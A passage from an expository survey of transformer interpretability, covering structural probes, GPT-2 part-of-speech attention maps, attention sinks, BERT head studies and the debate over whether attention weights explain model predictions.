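$$d_\ell(i,j) = \lVert B_\ell \mathbf{m}_i^{\ell} - B_\ell \mathbf{m}_j^{\ell} \rVert,$$

approximates the number of links between them in the parse tree, where $\mathbf{m}_i^{\ell}$ is the mixed vector of word $i$. An algorithm then connects the words into a tree with the smallest total distance. The share of correct links gives a score for each layer, and the gains in this score give an expected layer, as in Tenney and colleagues' work.

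The study used 50,000 single-clause English sentences, 40,000 for training. For all four sentence types, the overall structure had a later expected layer than the small structures in both sizes of BERT, which suggests that BERT builds trees from the bottom up. In GPT-2, the two kinds of structure had similar expected layers. As with POS tags, an expected layer does not mark the point where the model completes a phrase.

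The study also plots the words of single sentences as points on a plane, with one panel per layer, so that the distances between words match the probe's distances as closely as possible. Only these distances are meaningful, since the panels could be rotated freely. In "The authors beside the chef avoid spicy dishes", which the 12-layer BERT handled correctly, "authors" moves close to "avoid" around layer 5, after the subject phrase has formed. In "The consultants behind the architects avoid spicy dishes", where the model preferred the ungrammatical "avoids", the subject and verb come together earlier. The 24-layer BERT appears to have the opposite problem, since the subject and verb come together around layer 12 in its failed example but around layer 5 in a successful one.

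*Derivational Probing* takes this as a sign that there is a best time to connect subject and verb. But the two models chose the right sentence in 984 and 983 of 1,000 cases, so the comparison includes only 16 failures for one and 17 for the other. The pictured successes and failures also differ in the number of the second noun, which is singular in both successful sentences ("chef", "guard") and plural in both failures ("architects"). A fairer comparison would keep the nouns' number the same between the successful and failed sentences, and moving the subject–verb link to another layer would test whether its timing affects the answer.

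## Attention to each part of speech in GPT-2

Vig and Belinkov plotted GPT-2 small's attention weights as heat maps, one per part-of-speech tag, rather than training a probe. Each map has a row for each of the 12 layers and a column for each of the 12 heads in a layer. Layers and heads are numbered from 0, so layer 0 is the first layer.

The measurements used 10,000 sentences from a sample of 100,000 taken from English Wikipedia, which was not in GPT-2's training data. The part-of-speech tags came from spaCy, an automatic tagger, so its mistakes also affect the maps.

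### A head's share for each tag

Each cell shows the share of a head's attention that goes to words with a given tag, added up over all the sentences. Vig and Belinkov left out attention to the first token of each sentence, so the share is

$$P(\text{tag}) = \frac{\sum_{x} \sum_{i} \sum_{2 \le j \le i} a_{i,j}(x) \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{token } j \text{ has the tag}]}{\sum_{x} \sum_{i} \sum_{2 \le j \le i} a_{i,j}(x)}$$

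where $x$ runs over the sentences, $a_{i,j}(x)$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

Here are made-up attention weights for one head on "She saw the dog". Each row adds up to one, and the gaps are for later tokens, which a GPT-style model cannot attend to.

| Attending token | She (PRON) | saw (VERB) | the (DET) | dog (NOUN) |
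|---|---|---|---|---|
| She | 1.00 | | | |
| saw | 0.80 | 0.20 | | |
| the | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | |
| dog | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Total received | 2.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Without the first column, the weights add up to 1.10. The verb's share is 0.60 / 1.10, or 55%. The determiner's share is 36% and the noun's is 9%. If the first column were included, the pronoun's share would be 72.5% and the verb's only 15%.

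A second set of maps uses the row totals to show the share of attention that comes from each tag. Without the first column, the row totals are 0.20 for "saw", 0.40 for "the" and 0.50 for "dog", so the shares are 18%, 36% and 45%.

### What the heat maps show

Nouns receive 43% of the counted attention in layer 9, head 0, compared with a mean of 21% over all heads. For 13 of the 16 tags, at least one head gives the tag more than double its mean share.

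Heads that favour the same tag also tend to be at similar depths. The five heads with the highest shares for determiners are all in the first four layers, and the five for proper nouns are all in the last three. Five heads drawn at random from the 144 would all be in the last three layers about once in 1,300 draws. Checking 16 tags makes it more likely that at least one would show such a pattern by chance, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

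Vig and Belinkov suggest that determiners are a low-level property, whereas recognising names requires the wider context available in deeper layers. They also looked for the sentences with the largest single attention weight in each head. In layer 10, head 10, the pieces of an acronym such as "AMSA" attend to the phrase it stands for, "Australian Maritime Safety Authority". In layer 11, head 2, a comma attends to the place name before it, as in "Marietta, Georgia". Both patterns probably help GPT-2 predict the next token. Heads like these would give proper nouns a high share of attention even if the model had no general category for them.

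The maps for attention from each tag show a weaker effect. Only 7 of the 16 tags have a head that gives them more than double their average share. Punctuation forms the clearest cluster, with its top ten heads all in the last six layers. The comma head shows what such a head might do.

This weakness is partly arithmetic. A token's attention weights add up to one, so it has $1 - a_{i,1}$ left for tokens other than the first. The share from a tag therefore depends only on how common the tag is and how much its tokens attend to the first token. In the early layers, tokens give the first token little weight, so every head's shares are close to the tag frequencies. In later layers, a high share from punctuation means that punctuation gives the first token less weight than other tokens do. A head can roughly double the share from a tag only if it gives the first token at least half of its attention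 overall, a limit that does not apply to attention to a tag.

### What shapes the colours besides grammar

Even if a head's attention did not depend on grammar, common tags would still receive more of it than rare ones. This is why Vig and Belinkov compare each tag's share of a head's attention with the tag's mean share over all heads. But a head can double the mean much more easily for a rare tag. If the mean is 1%, the head only has to give the tag 2% of its attention. For nouns it has to give 42%, which layer 9, head 0 only just exceeds.

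Word order matters too, because more tokens can attend to an early token than to a late one. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over every token it can attend to in "She saw the dog". Excluding the first column, "saw" receives 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, "the" receives 1/3 + 1/4 and "dog" receives 1/4. The verb therefore gets 57% of the counted attention and the noun 13%, although each is one of three counted words. Comparing heads partly corrects for this, since every head can attend only to the current token and earlier ones.

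Splitting words into pieces further increases the attention counted for proper nouns, because every piece carries the word's tag. If the "ta" of "Mar-iet-ta" attends to the first two pieces to spell the name, that counts as attention to proper nouns.

The colour scales also vary by tag. The darkest cell for nouns represents about 43%, but an equally dark cell for a rarer tag may represent a much smaller share. Readers can therefore use shade to compare heads for one tag, but not to compare different tags.

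Leaving out the first token has the largest effect. On average, that token received 57% of attention, and in some heads over 97%. Vig and Belinkov called this "null attention" because other tokens seemed to attend to the first one by default when nothing else was relevant. In a head that gives the first token 97%, a noun share of 43% would be only about 1.3% of all its attention (43% of the remaining 3%), but its cell would be as dark as that of a head with the same noun share and no null attention.

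### Why the first token attracts attention

Researchers now call a token like this an attention sink. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, worked out how the sink arises in the same model. GPT-2 adds a learned constant $b$, the query bias, to every query in a head. The score between two tokens before scaling is therefore

$$q_i \cdot k_j = (W_q h_i) \cdot k_j + b \cdot k_j$$

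where $h_i$ is the attending token's hidden vector and $W_q$ is the head's query matrix. The last term does not depend on the attending token. If it is large for the first token, every later token gives that token a high score, whatever the words are. Suppose the first token's scaled score is 5 higher than the scores of 27 other tokens, which are all equal. The softmax then gives it $e^5 / (e^5 + 27)$, or 85% of the attention.

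The term is large because of the vector that GPT-2 adds for the first position. The first layer's feed-forward network turns this vector into one with very large values in three of the 768 coordinates, and the query bias in most later heads gives these three coordinates great weight. Ran-Milo and colleagues tested this by changing parts of the model while it processed 300 texts of 40 tokens each, including ordinary language, mathematics and code. The table gives the average attention weight that tokens in the second half of each text place on the first token, in the fourth to eleventh of the 12 layers.

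| Change to the model | Weight on the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the first word's embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Give the first token the second position's vector | 0.017 |
| Set the query bias to zero in every layer | 0.251 |
| Zero the key weights for the three large coordinates | 0.367 |
| Zero the key weights for three random coordinates | 0.563 |

Deleting the word makes almost no difference, but changing its position vector nearly eliminates the sink. This supports Vig and Belinkov's decision to leave the first token out of a study of grammar. It also suggests a simpler reading of a finding in *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) that heads in layers 6–11 increasingly attended to the first token. The study tentatively linked this to a more general "positional or topic-focused attention". The sink accounts for the positional part without involving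 the topic.

Ran-Milo and colleagues explain how GPT-2 produces a sink, but not why training leads to one. Other models have sinks without a query bias or position vectors, so this exact mechanism cannot explain every sink. The first token may become the sink partly because tokens attend only backwards. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that every later token can attend to the first one, while the first token takes in no information from the others, which makes it a stable anchor.

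A sink also lets a head do almost nothing. Softmax weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to add still has to put its attention somewhere. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, studied a task in which the model must output the average of the preceding tokens when a trigger appears and zero everywhere else. He proved that a one-layer softmax model can do this almost perfectly only if nearly all attention goes to the first token whenever there is no trigger. In a model with several layers, at least one layer must form a sink at some position. A model can solve the task without a sink if its attention weights do not have to add up to one, as in ReLU attention.

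*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a real head of this kind in Gemma 7B. The head responds strongly when the previous token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to a special token that marks the start of the text. That token has the shortest value vector, so even an attention weight near one adds little to the hidden vector.

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks also stop attention from mixing tokens so much that their vectors become alike. When they changed one word in a Gemma prompt, the change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors if the start token was missing. Removing that token may disrupt the model in other ways, so their training experiments are better evidence. Small models trained on passages of 128 tokens had almost no sinks, and sinks became more common with longer passages. Sinks are also more common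 in larger models. The first token gets an average weight above 0.8 in 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 78% in the 405-billion-parameter version.

The purpose of attention sinks is still not fully settled. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) contrasts the idea that the sink is a resting place for attention with the idea that models store information there for later use. Both predict the same attention pattern, so a heat map cannot show which is correct.

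### The lesson of layer 4, head 11

Vig and Belinkov also measured dependency alignment, the share of each head's attention that connects grammatically related words, such as a verb and its subject. It is highest in layer 4, head 11, at 0.42, so this head appears to track grammatical relations better than any other in GPT-2.

A second measure shows how much a head's weights change from one sentence to another:

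$$\text{Variability} = \frac{\sum_{x} \sum_{i} \sum_{j \le i} |a_{i,j}(x) - \bar{a}_{i,j}|}{2 \sum_{x} \sum_{i} \sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}(x)}$$

where $\bar{a}_{i,j}$ is the average weight from position $i$ to position $j$ over all sentences. The result lies between 0 and 1. A head that always gave all its attention to the previous token would score 0, because its weights would be the same whatever the words were.

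Layer 4, head 11, which simply attends to the previous token, scores 0.004, the lowest of all heads. Neighbouring tokens in this corpus are grammatically related 42% of the time, so the head's alignment is what attending by position alone would produce. The chance of a relation drops to 7% for tokens five places apart and 2% for those ten apart, which gives any short-range head an advantage. The layers with the shortest attention distances, 2 to 4, also have the highest alignment.

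The tag maps have the same weakness. Suppose a head attends to the previous token from nouns and to the first token from everywhere else. Its share of attention to determiners would be high because determiners often come just before nouns. The map would look the same if the head picked out determiners wherever they were. Comparing determiners next to the noun with those further away, as in "the dog" and "the very old dog", could distinguish these two explanations.

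In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) looked for position rules and grammar rules more directly. They had a language model write short programs that predict a head's attention from the text alone, then measured how well each program matched each head. In GPT-2, the best programs' predictions overlapped with the real attention by 69% on average. Many of these programs mainly predict attention to the first token, and programs based on syntax are more common in the middle layers.

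These labels are only a rough guide to what a head does. A head that gives 90% of its attention to the first token will match a first-token program well, regardless of where the other 10% goes. For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads, the best match was also a program written for a different head. Hayes and colleagues found that first-token programs dominate the early layers, but Vig and Belinkov found little attention to the first token in those layers.

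### Heads in BERT

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, included a position rule as a baseline. For each of the 144 heads in the 12-layer BERT, they took the word that received the most attention as the head's guess at a related word. They compared its accuracy with that of the best fixed rule, such as "always choose the next word". These are some of the results for the best head on each relation, in per cent:

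| Relation | Best head | Best fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and its noun | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Verb and its direct object | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Adjective and its noun | 75.6 | 68.3 |
| Noun and the noun it modifies | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| All relations together | 34.5 | 26.3 |

The determiner head cannot be following a fixed position rule, because the best such rule is right only half the time. The head for nouns that modify nouns is right 70.4% of the time, which seems high but is no better than its fixed position rule. No single head does well on all relations. The results concern pairs of words, so a head could find the noun for "the" without representing either word's part-of-speech tag.

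BERT also has sinks, but mostly at a different token, a special marker at the end of each text segment. In layers 6 to 10, this marker receives more than half of all attention. In the direct-object head, objects attend to their verbs while non-nouns mostly attend to the marker, so part of speech largely determines when the head is active. From layer 5 on, small changes in attention to the marker barely affect BERT's predictions, which Clark and colleagues take as support for the idea that heads are inactive when they attend to it.

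Whether heads specialise by part of speech may also depend on model size. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) tested attention to words that clarify the meaning of an ambiguous word, such as the verb "swung" in "He swung the bat" or the noun "pond" in "The pond was drained". In Pythia-14M, a very small GPT-style model, the heads that attended to these verbs were almost entirely separate from those that attended to the nouns. In the 410-million-parameter version, some heads attended to both, with some preference for nouns.

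The heat maps of layers and heads in Jo and Myaeng's (2020) *Roles and Utilization of Attention Heads in Transformer-based Neural Language Models* can look similar to Vig and Belinkov's, but each cell's colour shows how well a probe could predict a property of the sentence from that head's output. Jo and Myaeng sorted the heads in each layer by accuracy, so a column is a rank and not a particular head. A bright cell in their maps means that the head's output contains the information, whereas a dark cell in Vig and Belinkov's shows where the head's attention went.

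### BertViz and exBERT

*A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) presents BertViz, an interactive tool that lets people check such patterns sentence by sentence. It has three views. The first draws attention as lines between words. The second shows a thumbnail of every head in the model. The third colours the individual numbers in the query and key vectors to show which ones produce a large attention weight.

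Vig found a GPT-2 head that appeared to attend to verbs, and reported similar patterns on other inputs. The third view helps check such impressions. For layer 1, head 10, it shows that attention fades with distance and that the queries are nearly the same for every word after the first, which suggests that position matters more than content.

exBERT, which Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann (2019), in *EXBERT*, introduced, adds a search of tagged text. A user selects a token, and the tool finds the 50 tokens in a reference text with the most similar hidden vectors and counts their tags. Hoover and colleagues used *The Wizard of Oz* as the reference and hid the word "escape" in "The girl ran to a local pub to escape the din of her city". At an early layer, the matches were mostly punctuation and determiners, which are common everywhere. Some verbs appeared at layer 5, and verbs clearly led from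 layer 6, although prepositions remained a possibility for a while.

This compares one sentence with one book, so the layer numbers may not hold more widely. The tool's search by head is useful for checking position rules. For one BERT head (layer 2, head 0, both counted from 0), the strongest attention went to the next word in all 50 matches.

### Translating sentences with grammatical errors

In *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2025) used part of speech to describe how translation models respond to mistakes. They changed one article, preposition or noun ending per sentence in speeches from the European Parliament. They then ran four kinds of translation model on English and French input and studied the encoder, the part that processes the input sentence.

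They first looked for heads that help repair the error. In each layer, they switched off one head at a time and measured the distance between the wrong word's vectors and those of the correct word. The head whose removal left the largest distance was probably moving the wrong word towards the correct one. They called these heads "Robustness Heads" and grouped the heads' attention from the wrong word by the part-of-speech tag of the word receiving it.

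For a wrong article, the heads in English attended mainly to adjectives, nouns and proper nouns, while those in French attended mainly to nouns. Issam and colleagues point out that English adjectives usually come between the article and the noun, where they can determine whether the article is "a" or "an". For a wrong noun number, the heads attended mainly to adjectives and determiners, but much less to determiners in English. This makes sense because French articles mark number, unlike "the". For prepositions, the heads attended to verbs, nouns and determiners.

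The attention targets make grammatical sense, but many of them are also the words closest to the wrong word in the sentence. A head that always attended to the next word would produce much the same difference between English and French articles. The colour scales are relative to each model and type of error, so shades cannot be compared across panels.

Training the models on sentences with errors made them much more robust, but hardly changed which tags these heads attended to. For English article errors, for example, one model's attention to nouns rose only from 0.052 to 0.055. There was a larger change in how often the Robustness Head was also the head with the most influence on the wrong word's vector, especially in deeper layers. Determining whether the attention pattern is a response to the error would require measuring the same heads on the correct sentences.

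## The dispute over attention weights as explanations

Vig and Belinkov's heat maps show where GPT-2's attention goes. Since 2019, researchers have disputed whether attention weights also explain a model's outputs. The early experiments mostly used recurrent networks that classify whole texts, so applying their results to transformers and to part-of-speech tagging requires further argument.

### Different weights, same prediction

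*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested the common practice of highlighting the most attended words as the reason for a prediction. Its main model was a BiLSTM, an LSTM that reads in both directions, so each word's hidden vector can contain information about all the other words. A single attention layer averaged these vectors, and a classifier used the average to make its prediction. The tasks included judging film reviews, finding diabetes in hospital discharge notes and answering questions about news articles.

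If attention explains predictions, the most attended words should also matter most by other measures. Jain and Wallace used the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a word's input, and leave-one-out, which measures how much the output changes when the word is removed. They compared each measure's ranking of the words with the attention ranking using Kendall's τ, where 1 again means perfect agreement. Where the table gives a range, it covers the two classes in that task.

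| Task | Gradient, BiLSTM | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Gradient, model that processes words separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| News questions | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

Attention agrees much better with the gradient in the last column, where a word's vector contains no information about its neighbours. Jain and Wallace suspect that the BiLSTM spreads information between words before attention weighs them. They acknowledge that gradients are not a ground truth for importance either, and that unimportant words may add noise to τ.

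In a second experiment, they kept the hidden vectors fixed and changed only the attention weights. They shuffled the weights at random, and also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the classifier's output by at most 0.01. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative ones highlighted "was", yet the output was 0.01 both times. Shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

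The algebra makes this less surprising. With two classes, the classifier multiplies the averaged vector by its own weights $\theta$, so before the final conversion to a probability its score is

$$\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t = \sum_t \alpha_t (\theta \cdot h_t)$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the attention weight of word $t$ and $h_t$ its hidden vector. Each word supplies one number, and attention averages these numbers. Suppose they are −5 for "waste", −3 for "of", −5 for "time" and −1 for "film". Weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give a score of −4.4, and so do weights of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 0. Both mean a 1% probability of a positive review, although the second set ignores "waste" completely.

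Attention weights worked better as explanations when the model predicted diabetes. A few words in the notes are enough to decide these cases, and moving attention away from those words changed the output.

### Removing the most attended items

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested only whether attention weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, whatever those vectors contain. Their models classified questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten classes per task. Serrano and Smith set some attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to one, and ran the classifier again.

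Removing the most attended item usually changed the output probabilities more than removing a random one. But in the main recurrent models, which attend to whole sentences in the final layer, in 84–90% of cases neither removal changed the predicted class, partly because several sentences may each be enough to identify the topic.

Serrano and Smith then removed items in ranked order until the prediction changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They tried 16 models in which a recurrent or convolutional network first mixes information between words. In every one, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. In models without such a network, attention did about as well as gradients or better. This supports Jain and Wallace's suspicion that the mixing causes much of the trouble.

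The same criticism applies fairly directly to Niu and colleagues' GridLoc, which also computes attention weights from the vectors of a recurrent network.

### Why the alternative weights need a model

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the model that computes them. An attention layer learns its parameters together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace instead searched for new weights separately for each text, without requiring that any trained layer could produce them. The average film review in the data has 179 tokens, so the search could adjust 179 weights to preserve a single number, the model's prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that a fair alternative must be a whole trained model that makes similar predictions with different attention weights across the dataset.

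They first checked whether the tasks need attention. Giving all words equal weight lowered the F1 score only from 0.902 to 0.879 on film reviews and from 0.964 to 0.960 on news topics. If a model doesn't need attention, shuffling its weights shows little about attention in general, so they dropped the news task and the one on hockey and baseball.

They then trained adversaries, models that imitate the original's predictions while keeping their attention weights as different as possible. The training loss for each text is

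$$\text{difference in predictions} - \lambda \times \text{difference in attention weights}$$

where a larger $\lambda$ pushes the attention weights further apart. Such models do exist. One adversary for film reviews had an F1 score of 0.906, no worse than the original, although its weights differed from the original's by 0.405 on average (by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which cannot exceed 0.69). This partly confirms Jain and Wallace's finding, but the trained adversaries had to give up more accuracy in their imitation than the text-by-text search had suggested.

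As a last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave different sets of attention weights to a simple network that processes each word without its context. These are its F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
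| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original LSTM's weights helped the simple network more than the weights it learned itself, so they evidently mark informative words. The adversary's weights were mostly poor guides. However, this does not show which weights are faithful to the model they came from. The adversary scored 0.905 on film reviews with the same settings that gave the simple network only 0.700. Its LSTM had probably moved the useful information to the words it attended to. If so, its weights describe what it did quite well, even though they look odd.

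### Plausible and faithful explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that researchers often confuse faithful explanations with plausible ones, which need only convince people. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because they would distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation, but the highlights would not reflect the model's reasoning.

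Attention from determiners to their nouns is likewise convincing because it matches the grammar people already know. The match can correctly describe a head's behaviour without explaining why the model produced a particular word or tag.

Much of the disagreement comes from the standards that each side applies:

| Standard for an explanation | Result of the experiments |
|---|---|
| People find it convincing | Alternative weights are no objection, but none of these experiments asked people |
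| No very different weights give the same prediction | Attention mostly fails, with diabetes a partial exception |
| No trained model with similar predictions has very different weights | Attention fails on several tasks, though less badly |
| The weights mark words that are informative in themselves | Ordinary weights do well and adversarial ones mostly do not |
| The top-ranked items are the quickest to change the prediction | Attention often loses to gradients if the network has already mixed the words |

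According to Jacovi and Goldberg, the second standard assumes that similar decisions on similar inputs come from similar reasoning, and the third assumes that two models with the same predictions reason in the same way. Neither assumption is obviously true, since two programs can sort every list into the same order by different methods. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation method will be perfectly faithful, and propose measuring how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task or kind of input.

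### From text classifiers to taggers

Most of these classifiers have one attention layer between the words and the label. A transformer has many heads in many layers, and residual connections carry each word's own vector past all of them. Serrano and Smith warn that attention in such models may behave differently. There is some direct evidence that the problem also occurs in transformers. *Telling BERT's Full Story* (Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer, 2020) cites a 2019 study in which Pruthi and colleagues manipulated transformers' attention patterns with only a small loss of accuracy.

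Attention weights are harder to test as explanations for tagging because most tags need no context, as Tenney and colleagues' results for BERT's embeddings showed. Replacing the weights could leave those tags unchanged even if attention were essential for the rest. Part-of-speech information can pass from the embedding to the last layer through the residual additions and feed-forward networks, which an attention map doesn't show. An experiment like Jain and Wallace's would therefore have to report results for ambiguous words, such as "can" and "fish", separately.

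### Weights multiplied by vectors

Raw attention weights also don't reflect the length of the value vectors, as the first example with "can" and "fish" showed. The error can be large. A token with a weight of 0.8 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.08, while a token with a weight of 0.2 and a value vector of length 2 contributes 0.4. The second token contributes five times as much, but a heat map of the weights would show it as a quarter as strong.

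Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, propose plotting the length of the contribution instead:

$$\lVert \alpha_{i,j} f(x_j) \rVert, \qquad f(x) = (x W_V + b_V)\, W_O$$

Here $x_j$ is the hidden vector of token $j$, $W_V$ and $b_V$ turn it into a value vector, and $W_O$ is the matrix that the head applies before adding its result to the hidden vector of token $i$.

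They measured these lengths in the 12-layer BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. In an average head, the length of $f(x)$ typically varied between 0.78 and 1.22 times its mean, so the twenty-fold difference in the example is extreme. The head with the greatest relative spread had lengths from 0.96 to 12.66. The correction matters most for the segment marker that acts as BERT's attention sink. Its vectors tend to be short where its weight is high (rank correlation −0.69), so it contributes little. This fits Clark and colleagues' idea that heads attending to it are inactive. For ordinary words, weight and length were almost unrelated (−0.06).

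Part-of-speech maps may still need the correction. Kobayashi and colleagues found that rarer words tended to have longer vectors (rank correlation 0.75), but attention weights showed no such relation to word frequency. Determiners, prepositions and pronouns include many of the most common words, so a map of raw weights probably overstates their contribution relative to nouns and verbs, at least in BERT.

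Length is also an incomplete measure. Contributions of (2, 0) and (−2, 0) are both long but cancel out, and a long vector may lie in a direction that later layers ignore. Kobayashi and colleagues used their method to match German words with their English translations, and the matches were closer to human annotations than those from raw attention weights. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, this agreement is evidence that the method is plausible but not that it is faithful.

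### What a position contains

Attention maps label each position with a word, but an attention weight strictly relates one word to another only in the first layer, because later heads operate on vectors that already mix several words. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) estimated this mixture in BERT by using gradients to measure how sensitive each hidden vector is to each input token. The median share from a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, another token had the largest share in 30% of positions.

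Even so, Brunner and colleagues could use a learned linear map to pick out the original token from among those in the same text for 93% of last-layer vectors. An arrow to "can" in a high layer therefore usually leads to a vector that can still be identified as "can", but the head may be using the vector's information about "they" or "fish".

Pascual and colleagues compared the two levels. Within a head, attention matched gradient-based estimates of what each incoming vector contributes, with a correlation above 0.85 in 90% of BERT's heads. Attention was less informative about the contributions of the original input words. Heads in BERT's early layers mostly attend to preceding tokens and those in later layers to following ones, but the contributions of preceding and following input words were much more evenly balanced, especially after layer 4. The vectors for following tokens already contained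 earlier context, so later heads that attended to them received that context too.

Brunner and colleagues also proved that different attention weights can give exactly the same output from a head. Suppose the value vectors of three tokens are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3. Weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 average them to 2, and so do weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. BERT's heads use 64 numbers per token, so such alternatives always exist for texts of more than 65 tokens, but not necessarily for most single sentences. Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the attention pattern that cannot affect the head's output, which also removes the peak at BERT's segment marker. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, reject the formal arguments against attention. They likewise isolate a part of the weights, which they find necessary and sufficient for predicting the model's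 output in tasks that require context. The model did compute one particular set of weights, but the proof means that some of the detail in a heat map may have had no effect.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, try to trace attention back to the input words. Their attention rollout averages the heads in each layer, gives half of the total weight to the residual path, and multiplies the resulting matrices:

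$$\hat{A}_\ell = 0.5\,A_\ell + 0.5\,I, \qquad R_\ell = \hat{A}_\ell\, R_{\ell-1}, \qquad R_1 = \hat{A}_1$$

$A_\ell$ holds the average attention weights at layer $\ell$, where layer 1 is the first processing step. $I$ is the identity matrix, in which each token gives all its weight to itself.

Here is a made-up example with two tokens and two layers:

| Attending token | Weights in layer 1 (can, fish) | With residual | Weights in layer 2 (can, fish) | With residual |
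|---|---|---|---|---|
| can | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| fish | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.9 |

Information from "can" reaches "fish" at layer 2 by two paths, one through the layer 1 vector of "can" (0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08) and one through the layer 1 vector of "fish" (0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36). The rollout weight is their sum, 0.44, while the raw attention weight in layer 2 is 0.2.

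Abnar and Zuidema tested this on a six-layer transformer they trained to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token, measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed, and compared the resulting ranking with the attention weights. They also tried attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and finds the most that could flow from a word to the output. The table shows the average rank correlations.

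| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Rollout and flow both clearly improve on raw attention in the upper layers, but not in the first. The gain nearly disappeared when Abnar and Zuidema used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to classify sentiment. In that test, the last-layer correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. The earlier success on a small model with one narrow task is therefore weak evidence about larger models.

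Rollout also makes rough assumptions. It treats all heads as equally important and fixes the residual connection's share at one half, regardless of the vectors' lengths. Pascual and colleagues note that it omits the feed-forward networks. Abnar and Zuidema warn that both rollout and attention flow favour early tokens in GPT-style models. Attention sinks would add to this bias.

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) criticises the study for not using benchmarks that define relevance independently of the model. But if people supply the relevance labels, such a benchmark measures plausibility.

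### Tests on current models

Recent work has moved from asking whether attention is an explanation to asking which combination of heads predicts the effect of an intervention. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) gives each head a coefficient and scores an earlier piece of text $j$ by

$$\text{score}(j) = \sum_{\ell,h} c_{\ell,h}\, a_{\ell,h}(j)$$

where $a_{\ell,h}(j)$ is the attention that the generated text gives to $j$ in head $h$ of layer $\ell$. To learn the coefficients $c_{\ell,h}$, the method removes random sets of tokens and measures how this changes the model's output.

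Suppose a model continues "the key to the cabinets" with "is". One attention head gives "key" a weight of 0.1 and "cabinets" 0.7, while another gives them 0.6 and 0.1. A plain average puts "cabinets" slightly ahead, at 0.40 to 0.35. If removing words shows that the second head better reflects which words affect the prediction, a weighted average might use coefficients of 0.1 for the first head and 0.9 for the second. "Key" then scores 0.55 and "cabinets" 0.16.

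The learned scores were about as reliable as removing tokens separately for every example, with far less computation, even where plain averages were "quite inaccurate". Attention weights in large models evidently contain information about influence, but interventions are needed to find out which heads carry it. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to a model that reasons about images, using one attention feature per head, or 1,152 for a model with 32 layers of 36 heads. It takes these features only from examples with correct final answers. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that a good explanation should cover mistakes too, and different heads may matter in those cases.

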